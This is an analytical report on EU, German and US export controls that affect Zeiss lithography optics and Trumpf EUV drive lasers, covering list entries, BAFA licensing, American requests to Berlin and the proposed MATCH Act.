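For Zeiss's DUV lenses, the change was large. The new entry 3B501 covers the more precise immersion DUV machines, and like 3B001 it extends to specially designed components. The older entry had missed these machines because of one number in a formula. Both entries use a version of the Rayleigh criterion to calculate the smallest structure a machine can print, and both set the limit at 45 nanometres. In 3B001 the factor k1 is fixed at 0.35. An immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the highest in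 production, then comes out at

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres

and is free. In 3B501 the factor is 0.25, which gives

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres

and puts the same machine below the limit. With this factor, a 193-nanometre machine falls under the entry once its aperture exceeds about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot reach 1, so the entry leaves dry DUV machines alone.

The EU entry also requires that the machine can align a new pattern to within 1.50 nanometres of one it has already printed, a measure called dedicated chuck overlay. A slightly less accurate immersion machine is outside the entry even if its lens is just as good. If a lens fits machines both inside and outside the entry, the question is which machine Zeiss designed it for.

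One further sub-entry covers finished EUV masks that use blanks of the listed kind, and another covers pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off masks. Neither applies to Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's lasers.

The new entry, 3B501, at first repeated the line in 3B001 about light sources below 193 nanometres, so EUV machines fell under both. A correction of 9 February 2026 replaced the duplicate with the words "not used", as its Polish version shows (Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej, *Sprostowanie do rozporządzenia delegowanego Komisji (UE) 2025/2003*, 2026). The identical line in 3B001 still covers EUV machines, though someone who read only the correction might think the EU had freed them.

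The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions to its control lists. According to Mondaq, the Commission had considered using its power under Article 17(1) of the regulation to add these items to the EU list, because some Wassenaar participants were blocking them. It added them after the member states informed it on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, including as members of Wassenaar. Germany can therefore help to extend the EU list without Russian consent, but only if every other EU government agrees.

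### The update of November 2026

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 changed the list again on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by an export control software vendor, reports additions to 3B501 that include equipment "for EUV lithography" and for EUV masks. EUV machines and their parts were already on the list, although the first phrase might suggest they were new.

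Other accounts make a narrower reading more likely. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), based on the Commission's September announcement, lists equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks and reticles. *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026), a guide for Swiss exporters, also mentions inspecting EUV masks. None of the three names projection mirrors, collectors or drive lasers, or reports a change to the limits for carbon dioxide lasers. The update may still affect another part of Zeiss's business, because the company also makes instruments that examine EUV masks.

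The accounts differ on where the additions came from, though an exporter needs a licence either way. Bollhalder describes some of them as the EU's own controls that go beyond the international regimes. The Brussels Times, following the Commission, describes them as further commitments that member states accepted within Wassenaar. The Commission has a legal reason to prefer the second description, because Article 17(1) does not let it create its own controls.

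### What Germany added in July 2024

Germany's July 2024 additions to its national control list did not include EUV mirrors or drive lasers. A national list under the EU regulation can cover only items that Annex I leaves out, and both parts were already in Annex I, so adding them would have had no effect.

The government described the additions as "emerging technologies" with both civilian and military uses, and said it wanted to promote their development while preventing their uncontrolled spread. It expected the new rules to affect only a few specialised companies and research institutions, and to produce a mid-double-digit number of cases. The additions covered quantum computers, among other things. Germany modelled its numbering on the EU's, so its entries for software (3D1907) and technology (3E1905) probably cover the same things as 3D507 and 3E505 in the EU's later list. 3D507 covers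 software that reconstructs a chip's layout from microscope images, and 3E505 covers the technology of gate-all-around transistors, the type in the newest chips.

The Bundesregierung's document gives a more direct clue about lasers. None of the Section B entries it names as controlling technology is in category 6, which covers sensors and lasers. Some of the additions in category 3 could still have applied to EUV accessories such as pellicles, which Annex I did not yet cover in 2024.

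The German additions prepared the way for the EU's. The EU added quantum computers and gate-all-around technology to its common list sixteen months later, after several governments had controlled such items nationally. If Berlin wanted to control an unlisted part of the EUV supply chain, such as a generator for Trumpf's amplifiers, it could likewise put the part on its own list first and persuade other EU governments later.

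### Know-how, software and technicians

Sharing technology can count as an export even when Zeiss or Trumpf ships no goods. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing the equipment in category 3B, and entries 6E001 and 6E002 do the same for lasers. The control extends to technology "required" for the purpose, which the annex defines as the portion responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A recipe for depositing the layers of an EUV mirror meets this test, and it remains controlled even if the recipient wants to use it to coat a telescope mirror. The controls don't apply to published information, basic research or the information needed for a patent application.

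Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing and producing lithography equipment, but not for using it, which in the annex includes operation, maintenance and repair. Other entries in category 3E control technology for using some items, but not lithography machines. A manual for replacing a mirror therefore needs no licence unless it also reveals how Zeiss makes or tests the mirror. Since "production" includes assembly and testing, it can overlap with "use", and a detailed calibration manual could count as either.

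The rules for software are stricter. Entry 3D002 covers software specially designed for the use of EUV and immersion DUV machines. A general note exempts the minimum machine-readable code that a customer needs to install, run, check or repair an item whose export the authority has already approved. This exemption can cover an update that fixes a fault in a licensed machine, but probably not one that makes the machine faster or more precise, because that goes beyond the minimum.

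The regulation also controls technical assistance, which includes repairs, training and advice, whether on site or by telephone. For items in Annex I, a provider needs a licence if the authority has told it that the items may serve one of the catch-all uses. If the provider knows of such a use, it must inform the authority. Printing civilian chips is not one of those uses. Under the EU rules alone, a German technician who carries no listed part, software or production technology could therefore repair such a machine in a Chinese chip factory without a licence from BAFA.

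### The limits of the catch-all control

The same problem arises for goods on neither list, because commercial chipmaking is not a use that lets BAFA apply the catch-all control. A conventional military use counts only in a country under an arms embargo.

It is not certain that China is such a country. The regulation covers embargoes that rest on a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. European leaders announced the embargo on China in a political declaration in June 1989, after the Tiananmen Square massacre. An exporter could argue that a declaration does not meet the definition, and BAFA could answer that the EU has treated it as an arms embargo ever since. Even if BAFA is right, it must connect the part with military goods. It would have a case if the part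 were for a factory that makes chips for missiles as well as telephones, but not if the factory supplied only telephone makers.

Under Article 10 of the regulation, BAFA can also rely on another member state's national list. The Commission published a new collection of these lists on 7 July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). If the Dutch list covers an immersion machine that the EU entry misses, Germany can apply the Dutch list to components that the Dutch entry also covers.

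Brokers, who arrange sales between countries outside the EU, face lighter rules in Germany than in the Netherlands. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the Netherlands has extended its control on brokers to unlisted goods with weapons-related or military uses, while Germany has not. A dealer in Munich who arranges the sale of an unlisted laser from South Korea to China is therefore outside this control, whatever the laser's intended use.

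### General licences and BAFA's decision

For a listed item, the destination determines how much work the exporter has. For the United States, Japan and the other countries under the main EU general licence, EU001, the exporter does not need to apply for an individual licence. EU001 covers nearly everything in Annex I except a group of especially sensitive items, which does not include lithography components or carbon dioxide lasers. The exporter must register with BAFA and report its exports, and may not use the licence if it knows of a catch-all use. BAFA can exclude a company it has reason to distrust, but Germany cannot remove a country from EU001 by itself, because EU law sets the list of countries.

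For other destinations, including Taiwan, South Korea and China, Zeiss or Trumpf normally applies for an individual or global licence. It applies to BAFA online, with a technical description, the contract and a signed statement from the customer about the end use. Companies exporting listed goods must also name a member of their management who is personally responsible for export control. BAFA's engineers check which list entry covers the item, and other staff assess the customer and the risk of diversion. A company that wants certainty before it signs a contract can make a preliminary inquiry. If no licence is necessary, the company can ask BAFA for a document confirming this, called a Nullbescheid ("zero notice").

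BAFA decides routine cases itself. It refers applications that are important to foreign or security policy to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs, which consults the Foreign Office and, where necessary, other ministries. BAFA is subordinate to the economy ministry and must follow its instructions. An application to send an EUV mirror to China would almost certainly go to the ministry, so the federal government would make the decision and BAFA would issue it. German exporters have complained since 2023 about how long such decisions take.

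An exporter that is refused a licence can file an objection with BAFA and then sue in the administrative court in Frankfurt. The courts leave the government wide discretion on foreign policy, so a lawsuit is more likely to succeed if it challenges the wrong classification of an item than if it challenges a political judgment about China. Exporting a listed item without a licence is a criminal offence.

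### Six shipments

Zeiss needs no licence to send an EUV projection mirror from Oberkochen to ASML in Veldhoven. The mirror is a component under 3B001, but Annex IV, which lists the goods that need a licence for transfers within the EU, does not include lithography optics. The 2025 changes to Annex I affected Annex IV only slightly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). German law does require a licence for some transfers within the EU when the goods' final destination is outside it, but it is doubtful whether this applies to mirrors that ASML first builds into a machine.

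The second shipment is a complete drive laser from Ditzingen to ASML's laboratory in San Diego. It exceeds the limit for pulsed carbon dioxide lasers, so it needs a licence, which EU001 provides. Trumpf sends the laser without waiting for a decision and reports the export afterwards. If ASML later moved it from California to Asia, US export law would apply, and BAFA's influence would depend on any conditions or end-use assurances in the original sale.

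A replacement collector mirror for a chip factory in Taiwan may need a German licence, depending on who sells it. If Zeiss had the contract with the factory and shipped the mirror directly, it would need a licence from BAFA. A global licence would suit repeated deliveries better than a new application for each mirror. More often, ASML, which services the machine, would sell the part and apply for a licence in the Netherlands. But if the mirror were still in Oberkochen when ASML applied, the Dutch authorities would normally have to consult Germany, whose objection would bind them. BAFA can therefore have a veto over a spare part stored in Germany, even though it has none over the machine. The licence for the original machine would not cover the mirror, because the exemption for repairs covers information and software but not hardware.

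A lens for a DUV machine in a Chinese chip factory can need a licence or not, depending on the machine. Zeiss sells its lithography optics to ASML, so a direct sale would be unusual, but a lens might come to Germany for repair and have to go back. The annex covers used goods as well as new ones, and the return trip is an export like any other. There are three possibilities:

- The lens belongs to an immersion machine with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres. It has been on the EU list since November 2025, and the exporter needs an individual licence.
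- The lens belongs to an immersion machine with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres. The EU entry does not cover it, but BAFA may be able to require a licence on the basis of another country's national list.
- The lens belongs to a dry DUV machine with a 193-nanometre source. Neither lithography entry covers it, and only another entry, such as the one for large aspheric optics, or the catch-all control could apply.

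For the fifth shipment, a Chinese machine-tool maker orders a 12-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser from Trumpf to cut sheet steel. The laser runs continuously and is below the 15-kilowatt limit, so it needs no licence under 6A005. A 12-kilowatt fibre laser for the same job would need one, because the limits for lasers with a wavelength of around 1 micrometre are much lower, and the exemptions for industrial models end at 10 kilowatts. Trumpf would still need the licence if it built the fibre laser into a cutting machine, provided the laser was the machine's principal element and the buyer could easily remove it.

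The carbon dioxide laser matters more for EUV, since Trumpf's drive laser grew out of cutting lasers of this type. Even if the Chinese company wanted to turn it into an amplifier for a Chinese EUV source, the laser would still be a standard product below the limit. Trumpf would not have to tell BAFA unless it knew of a weapons-related or military use. But if the company asked Trumpf to adapt the laser for firing at tin droplets, Trumpf would be making a specially designed component for an EUV machine. Entry 3B001 covers such components whoever builds the machine, so Trumpf would have to apply for a licence.

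In the last case, an engineer in Oberkochen emails design files to a company in China. Files that show how to polish, coat or measure an EUV mirror are technology under 3E001, and sending them without a licence is as illegal as sending the mirror without one. Uploading them to a server that the Chinese company can access also counts as an export. Brochures, published patents and manuals that explain only how to clean the outside of the mirror's housing don't need a licence. For a government worried about a Chinese copy of the optics, this may be the most important of the six cases, because customs officers have no shipment to inspect and the production files could help the recipient make its own mirrors, whereas a single mirror would help it build one machine at most.

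## What Washington asked of Berlin and what Berlin did

In early 2024 US officials reportedly asked the German government to get Zeiss to pull back from shipping parts to China, and Berlin neither agreed nor refused. German checks on exports to China had already slowed in 2023, and Zeiss's lenses for the more precise immersion DUV machines have needed an export licence since November 2025. No evidence directly links either change to an American request, and almost everything known about the requests comes from anonymous sources.

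### Three degrees of pressure

News reports use "pressure" for anything from a question at a meeting to a threat that changes a law. It helps to separate three degrees:

- Request: US officials asked Berlin for something specific.
- Change: Berlin altered a rule, or the way it handles licences, in the direction the Americans wanted.
- Cause: Berlin made the change because the Americans had asked.

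A reliable account from someone who knows about the talks is enough to establish that Washington made a request. A change in German licensing leaves other evidence, such as a new entry in a control list or longer waits for export licenses. It is hardest to show that the request caused the change. Unless an official admits it, the best evidence would be a change that came soon after the request, closely matched it and had no better explanation.

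The evidence of all three is strong in the Dutch case. In 2023 US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel some of ASML's shipments to China before new restrictions took effect, according to Bloomberg's *US Faces Pushback on More China Chip Curbs as Election Nears* (2024). Tordoir and Meyers's *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* (2024), a paper for the think tank Centre for European Reform, also attributes the Dutch decision in 2023 to control a wider range of machines to American persuasion.

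EU member states still run their own export controls, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out, so Washington has to take such requests to each capital. In Germany, they go to the chancellery or the economy ministry.

### The chemicals talks of April 2023

The first known German debate about joining the American effort concerned chemicals. On 27 April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Chancellor Olaf Scholz's government was discussing limiting exports of chipmaking chemicals to China. According to the version of the report in the Taipei Times (2023), the proposal was part of a package that would have cut off China's access to goods and services for making advanced chips. The limits would have stopped the German companies Merck KGaA and BASF from selling some of their products there. The talks were at an early stage, and the officials involved knew a decision could damage business with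 China, Germany's largest trading partner.

One of Bloomberg's sources said the quickest method would be to add the goods to Germany's national dual-use list, because international lists and treaties would take too long. Berlin did this fifteen months later for quantum computers and other items.

It is unclear whether Washington had asked for the chemical controls. Scholz and his economy minister, Robert Habeck, were in close contact about them with European allies and with the United States, which wanted to block China's access to key technologies worldwide. But officials in Berlin told Bloomberg that there was no American pressure, only a strong wish to cooperate and "close ranks on China". According to airfreight.news, Habeck had said in an interview that March that the United States was not pressing Germany to cut its economic links with China, and that Berlin wanted to reduce the risks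 of relying on China too heavily. These denials carry limited weight because a government has an interest in presenting its policy as its own, but none of Bloomberg's anonymous sources contradicted them.

China's objection is better documented. Its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met Habeck in Berlin on the day the report appeared and raised concerns about German export restrictions, and his ministry published a statement about the meeting. That Friday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised countries that restrict exports to China in the name of reducing dependence.

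The same Friday, a spokesperson for Scholz's office told Reuters that it was "not currently pursuing any plans" to ban exports of chip chemicals to China, according to Silicon UK's *Germany Denies Chip Making Chemical Export Ban To China*. An economy ministry spokesperson said they had not heard of a ban and that there were no related plans for stricter dual-use rules. The chancellery added that its talks with foreign partners were confidential, which suggests that there were some. The word "currently" left room for a later decision, but Scholz had still not taken a position in March 2024.

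The chemicals episode therefore involved no confirmed American request and no change in German policy. It is also unclear whether China's protest stopped the plan. The denial came within a day of the protest, but the talks had been tentative from the start.

### Slower exports to China in 2023

German exporters noticed a change a few months later. On 25 October 2023 SÜSS MicroTec, a Bavarian maker of chip manufacturing equipment, cut its sales forecast for the second time in three months because deliveries worth €23.5 million were stuck at customs. Its shares fell 11 percent immediately and another 12 percent the next day. The company told Burger and Hübner (2023) of Reuters that the trade rules had not changed, but that customs had inspected shipments to China much more closely since August. Customs officers were also passing more cases to BAFA, which took two to five months over each but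 had not rejected any.

A Trumpf spokesperson similarly said that the authorities were reviewing exports of high-tech products to China, "which include our lasers", more thoroughly than in previous years. Trumpf gave no figures, and its statement probably concerned industrial lasers more than EUV drive lasers, which can be shipped to Veldhoven without a licence.

According to the Asia-Pacific Committee of German Business, a lobby group, BAFA seemed to be examining applications more closely or referring them to the economy ministry more often. Companies were also trying harder to get a certificate that their products were unobjectionable, probably BAFA's "zero notice". This would fit officials applying the same rules more strictly and asking for proof about goods they would once have let through without it.

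The evidence is mixed, however. German customs did not confirm the companies' account and said that it targeted its inspections to avoid unnecessary delays. Siltronic, which makes silicon wafers, had no trouble meeting the requirements. Aixtron, another equipment maker, had satisfied customs early in 2023 by adjusting its machines so that customers could not use them for 5G networks or radar. Aixtron's case suggests that officials were worried about what the equipment could make, an ordinary export control concern that they could have had without prompting from Washington.

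Overall, the companies' accounts make a change in practice likely, at least for some firms. There are several possible reasons for it.

Burger and Hübner connect the delays with the German government's July 2023 China strategy, in which it urged companies to depend less on Chinese demand. SÜSS dated the stricter inspections to the following month. But the connection rests mainly on that timing, and advice to diversify is not by itself an instruction to customs officers to hold shipments. Habeck had suggested in March that Germany could restrict exports to China to protect its technological lead, so some in the government had their own reasons for caution before any reported American request about Zeiss.

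BAFA was also overworked. When opposition members of parliament asked about the long waits, the government blamed extra work from Russia's war against Ukraine and from a programme to contain energy costs that BAFA also had to run. *Processing Times for Export Licenses*, a page by the optics and high-tech industry association SPECTARIS, reports that BAFA had been given 23 more posts but that many applications still took more than half a year and some more than a year. By that standard, the two to five months SÜSS described were not unusually long. A backlog explains BAFA's slow decisions better than it explains why customs began sending it more cases from August.

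The China strategy and the backlog together account for the delays without American influence, though such influence is also possible. Slow licensing would be a discreet way to oblige Washington, since it requires no published rule and no refusal that an exporter could challenge in court. But nobody in the Reuters account mentions an American request. The first report of a request about Zeiss appeared more than four months later, and it did not name SÜSS's equipment or Trumpf's lasers.

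The government's next steps do not look like a concession to Washington either. From September 2023 the economy ministry and BAFA introduced several packages to speed up licensing, the second of which gave BAFA more power to decide cases itself. In January 2024 they introduced General Licence No. 41, which lets exporters supply spare parts for dual-use goods without a separate application. The parts can be worth up to 25 percent of the value of the main item, which must have been licensed by BAFA or covered by an EU general licence. The licence applies to all countries not under an arms embargo, so whether exporters can use it for China depends on whether the EU's 1989 declaration counts as an embargo, which is unsettled. It would not normally help with ASML machines, because they are exported under Dutch licences. But it made spare parts easier to export just as US officials were becoming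 concerned about the flow of such parts to Chinese chip factories.

### The request about Zeiss

Bloomberg published the first report of a specific American request to Berlin about EUV or DUV suppliers on 6 March 2024, and the South China Morning Post carried it as *US calls for Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs*. According to people familiar with the matter, the Biden administration wanted to bring Germany and South Korea into its existing export control agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. It wanted the German government to get Zeiss to pull back from shipping optical components for advanced chipmaking to China. It hoped for an agreement before the G7 summit in June.

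Dutch officials also hoped that Germany would join. The report gives no reason, but an obvious one is that the Netherlands was risking Chinese retaliation over machines with German optics. In late March President Xi Jinping told the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that cutting industrial supply chains would lead to "division and confrontation". *Watching China in Europe* (2024), a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, describes this as a veiled threat. If Berlin had tightened its rules that spring, the Dutch request might have influenced the decision as much as the American one.

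Washington's interest in Zeiss follows from ASML's reliance on suppliers. Tordoir and Meyers argue that China cannot rebuild ASML's whole supply chain at once, and that a plausible intermediate step would be to buy parts directly from those suppliers. The reports do not specify which Zeiss products the Americans had in mind, and what Berlin would have had to do depends on which products they meant.

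The request is least likely to have been about EUV mirrors. Exporting them already required a licence, and the Dutch government was keeping complete EUV machines out of China, so there should have been no machines there to repair. BAFA could have refused any application to supply a Chinese developer. Lenses and spare parts for immersion DUV machines fit the request better. Chinese factories had many of these machines, and the lenses were not yet on the EU control list. Berlin could have stopped direct shipments by adding the lenses to the national control list or by quietly asking Zeiss not to ship them. The German Marshall Fund also mentions Zeiss products for finding defects in wafers, which a Chinese chipmaker could use without buying a new lithography machine.

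The reported request concerned only Zeiss. Tordoir and Meyers include Trumpf among the companies that had drawn Washington's attention, but they do not describe any US request to Berlin about Trumpf's lasers.

### Scholz's trip and the American visit

US officials took the request to Berlin in person a month later. In the week of 8 April 2024, Alan Estevez, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, and other senior officials visited the Netherlands to ask that ASML stop servicing restricted machines in China. They then went to Berlin to discuss similar curbs. Chancellery officials neither supported the proposal nor rejected it outright, Bloomberg reported on 12 April. They pointed instead to Scholz's upcoming trip to China.

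Scholz left that weekend with a business delegation that included Zeiss chief executive Karl Lamprecht. He was due to meet Xi the following Tuesday, and Bloomberg expected chip controls to be high on the agenda. Either agreeing to restrict Zeiss just before the meeting or publicly refusing the United States would have been awkward. A Zeiss spokeswoman said only that the company was in contact with ASML and with officials.

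The Dutch answered more clearly, telling the Americans that it was too early for new measures and that they wanted to see how the latest restrictions worked. Japan also resisted, and both countries wanted to know who would win the US presidential election in November. Germany had the same reason to wait, although Bloomberg does not report that Berlin was thinking this way.

The German Marshall Fund's newsletter reports that Americans, Dutch and Japanese had come to Berlin in recent months to press for controls, with Zeiss as the main target. It quotes a European executive following the debate, who said that Germany "does not want to join this club" and did not want a fight with China. The executive may have been well informed but was not speaking for the government.

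Bloomberg's two reports rely on anonymous sources. In March, Reuters (2024) cited a source of its own, who confirmed only the request to stop ASML from servicing Chinese customers' machines. The US National Security Council and Commerce Department declined to comment. Tordoir and Meyers link to Bloomberg's April article, so their account of German reluctance is not fully independent. In *Deutschland muss Exportkontrollen strategischer gestalten*, a memo for the German Council on Foreign Relations, Medunić writes in general terms that the United States was urging Germany to adopt its own controls, but does not establish what Washington wanted from Zeiss.

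Even so, Washington very probably made the request. The two Bloomberg reports, published five weeks apart, agree, the second describes a specific visit and reply, and the German Marshall Fund names the same target. The exact wording is much less certain. "Pull back" could mean a complete stop, fewer shipments or closer checks on customers.

### Why Berlin had little reason to agree

Tordoir and Meyers give two reasons for Germany's reluctance: it wanted to protect companies with large sales in China, and it feared Chinese retaliation. Using annual reports for 2022–23 and 2023, they put the companies' dependence on China as follows:

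| Company | Total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €27.6 billion | €7.2 billion | 26% |
| Zeiss | €10.1 billion | €1.9 billion | 19% |
| Trumpf | €5.4 billion | €0.6 billion | 11% |

The figures for Zeiss and Trumpf cover the whole companies. Zeiss's business in China includes medical lenses and industrial measuring machines, and Trumpf's includes machines for cutting and bending metal. Because Zeiss sells its complete lithography optics only to ASML, a ban on shipping lithography parts directly to China would have cost Zeiss far less than €1.9 billion. The larger danger was that China might retaliate against Zeiss's other products, or that stricter controls on ASML would reduce its orders for lenses.

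The concern about retaliation went beyond these companies, because Germany exported more to China as a share of its economy than any other EU country. China had until then responded fairly mildly to chip controls, for example by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Tordoir and Meyers warned that China might retaliate more strongly once it depended less on Western chipmaking technology.

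They nevertheless recommended that Germany and the European Commission join the talks between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so that Europe could bargain over what the controls should cover and get something in return, such as guaranteed access to American and Asian chip technology. Germany was evidently still outside the talks when they published this advice on 2 May 2024.

### Rule changes after the request

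Germany's first formal change, the July 2024 additions to its national list, took effect about fifteen weeks after the American visit. The additions do not match the American request, although the timing would allow a connection. Berlin could have included immersion DUV lenses in the package, but they would have been out of place among emerging technologies because chipmakers had used them for well over a decade.

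The July list may still reflect broader cooperation with Washington, since several governments adopted similar controls. In that case, Washington would have planned the controls jointly with other governments rather than made a demand about Zeiss. The list also marks a change from April 2023, when the economy ministry told reporters it had no related plans for stricter dual-use rules.

The change that best matches the reported American request came twenty months later, in November 2025, when the EU added Zeiss's lenses for the more precise immersion DUV machines to its control list with Germany's agreement. American influence on this rule probably came through the Netherlands, whose national controls the EU was partly adopting. By agreeing, Berlin protected a common European market in which exporters face the same list, and avoided singling out a German company at an American official's request.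 BAFA can still grant licences for the lenses. The addition meets the test for a change in the rules, but the American contribution was at most indirect. It is impossible to tell whether Berlin would have agreed without the 2024 request, though the Dutch and other EU governments had enough reasons to want a single list.

### The Trump administration and the Merz government

It is not established whether President Donald Trump's second administration has made a request of its own to Berlin. His first administration's known campaign against EUV exports to China targeted the Dutch government. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House has shown less interest in new controls on chipmaking equipment than it did under Biden. A researcher quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025) thought it was avoiding them because they could endanger a trade deal with China.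 *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that the administration had not substantively updated the US rules since December 2024 and had considered loosening them. The administration therefore had less reason to press Berlin over Zeiss, though it could have done so privately.

Congress has pressed harder. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that threatens all allied governments with US action if they do not adopt controls on chipmaking equipment similar to American ones.

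The government of Friedrich Merz, who succeeded Scholz in May 2025, has opposed the bill. On 30 November 2026 Germany joined France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden in supporting the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in Western disagreements, but it was relaying a Politico report. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) also reports support from major EU powers. Zeiss warned that the American measures would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains.

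Germany can support the Dutch and still accept some new controls. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU shared the American aim of preventing dangerous misuse of advanced technology, but that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. He told the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who took part by video, the same thing, according to the German news agency report on BÖRSE ONLINE. Under this position, Berlin could accept a negotiated restriction on Zeiss but reject the same restriction in an American law.

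Berlin still has conflicting interests in China. On a visit to Beijing in May 2026, the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said that Germany needed to counter unfair competition but that EU trade measures should not harm exports to China (Bloomberg, *Germany’s Reiche Tells EU to Avoid Harming Exports to China*, 2026). Two months later, German officials were compiling China's economic weak points for use in a possible trade war, according to *歐洲病夫變戰貓！德國編制中國經濟弱點 晶片供應鏈為貿易戰利器* (魏, 2026), a Taiwanese account of a Bloomberg report.

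Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments have become tougher on China because of its industrial overcapacity and control of supply chains, but do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI. Germany could therefore restrict optics or lasers after an American request but for reasons of its own, such as responding to Chinese limits on rare earths. Judging whether the request caused the restriction would require knowing what Berlin had already planned.

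## How US law can reach the German parts without Berlin

The United States can require an American licence for a German product that contains American parts or was made using American technology. So far it has mostly spared Germany. Its rules of December 2024, the broadest yet on chipmaking equipment, exempt exports from Germany. The MATCH Act, which Congress was still trying to pass in early December 2026, could end that exemption. It covers any allied country that makes important components of chipmaking equipment, without naming Germany.

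### How a German part becomes subject to US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first has to determine whether these regulations apply to an item. If they do, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer.

American-made goods stay under US export regulations wherever they go. If Trumpf bought a sensor in Ohio and resold it to China as a spare part, US law would still apply to the sensor.

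When a German company builds American parts into its own product, the regulations apply to the whole product if the American share is large enough:

US share = value of controlled US parts and software ÷ price of the German product

For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25 percent controlled American content by value. Controlled content means parts that would themselves need a licence to go to China, so ordinary American screws and cables don't count. A laser that sells for €10 million would need more than €2.5 million of controlled American content to cross the threshold.

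US export rules apply to some goods if they contain any controlled American content, however little. Since 2023 these have included certain immersion DUV machines bound for advanced chip production in China, unless the country exporting the machine also controls it. An ally can therefore avoid the American rule by adopting a similar one.

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers goods made abroad directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. BIS has written several versions, each for particular goods and buyers. The 2020 version for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, described in AJOT's *Restricts Products Designed and Produced with U.S. Technologies*, covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's specifications on certain American equipment. The factory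 needed a licence only if it knew the chips were going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

BIS also names individual companies on its Entity List. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company almost anything subject to the regulations. An ordinary listing does not cover a purely German product, but BIS can attach a version of the foreign direct product rule to a company's entry, as it did with Huawei. The same German part may then need an American licence for one Chinese buyer but not for another.

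### A mirror and a laser under these tests

The American share of a Zeiss mirror or a Trumpf drive laser is not public, so the result of the 25 percent test can only be estimated. A mirror almost certainly falls below the threshold, because most of its value comes from Zeiss's own work in Oberkochen. The glass block could come from Corning in New York State or Schott in Germany, which both make suitable glass. An American block would be a small part of the price, and it would count only if it needed a US licence for China.

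To apply the foreign direct product rule to the mirror, BIS would have to show that Zeiss used controlled American technology or software to make it, or that an essential machine in the plant was a product of such technology or software. Zeiss and ASML developed the measuring machine for High-NA mirrors themselves, but little is known about the origin of its software and electronics, or of the coating and ion-beam equipment.

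US law can reach the drive laser more easily. Access Laser, which has supplied the small lasers that start the pulse, is based in Washington State, so at least some of Trumpf's systems have probably contained an American component. But a laser of a few watts costs little compared with the amplifiers and may not count as controlled. The drive laser's electronics matter more. Its more than 450,000 parts must include computer chips, and nearly every chip factory uses American equipment. Recent versions of the foreign direct product rule treat a chip inside a product as a sufficient link to US technology.

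By the same reasoning, Washington would have a better claim to the whole projection system that Zeiss delivers to ASML than to a single replacement mirror, even though only Zeiss can make the mirrors. The system has sensors and motors that hold its mirrors in position, whereas a bare mirror contains no chips.

### Germany's exemption in the December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024 BIS published two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers certain advanced chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, bound for any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular Chinese companies on the Entity List. Under both, a chip inside the foreign product can provide the link to the United States.

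Germany is one of more than thirty countries whose exports BIS exempted. The list, in a supplement to Part 742 of the regulations, also includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption depends on where the shipment starts, so a laser that Trumpf sent to China from Ditzingen would qualify, but the same laser sent from a warehouse in Singapore would not.

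German companies have had little trouble with these rules because of the exemption, but BIS granted it by regulation and can withdraw it the same way, without asking Germany. Even with the exemption, American-made parts remain under US law when a German company resells them.

### How the MATCH Act covers Germany without naming it

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would direct American officials to list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot make well, press allies to control it, and apply US law to exports from allies that don't. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Three definitions determine which allies the bill covers.

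An "allied supplier country" is any country that produces "covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment" and is not itself a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Covered equipment includes "a component therefor" if no country of concern makes an equally good version in high volume. The item must also be an "applicable item", which means that the United States already regulates it or could do so. For that, a foreign product needs only one of the following:

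- a link to American technology through the way it was made
- more than zero percent controlled American content
- a chip that someone presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment.

Zeiss's complete optics fit these definitions well. They are components of lithography machines, China has no equal to them, and their electronics provide the American link. If officials put them on the list, Germany becomes an allied supplier country. Under the bill, components in the American list entry 3B001 qualify unless officials decide otherwise. That entry, like the EU entry with the same number, includes specially designed components of EUV machines, and Trumpf's drive laser would probably count as one. Germany also has firms that make complete chipmaking machines, such as Aixtron, so it could come under the bill even if officials left Zeiss and Trumpf out.

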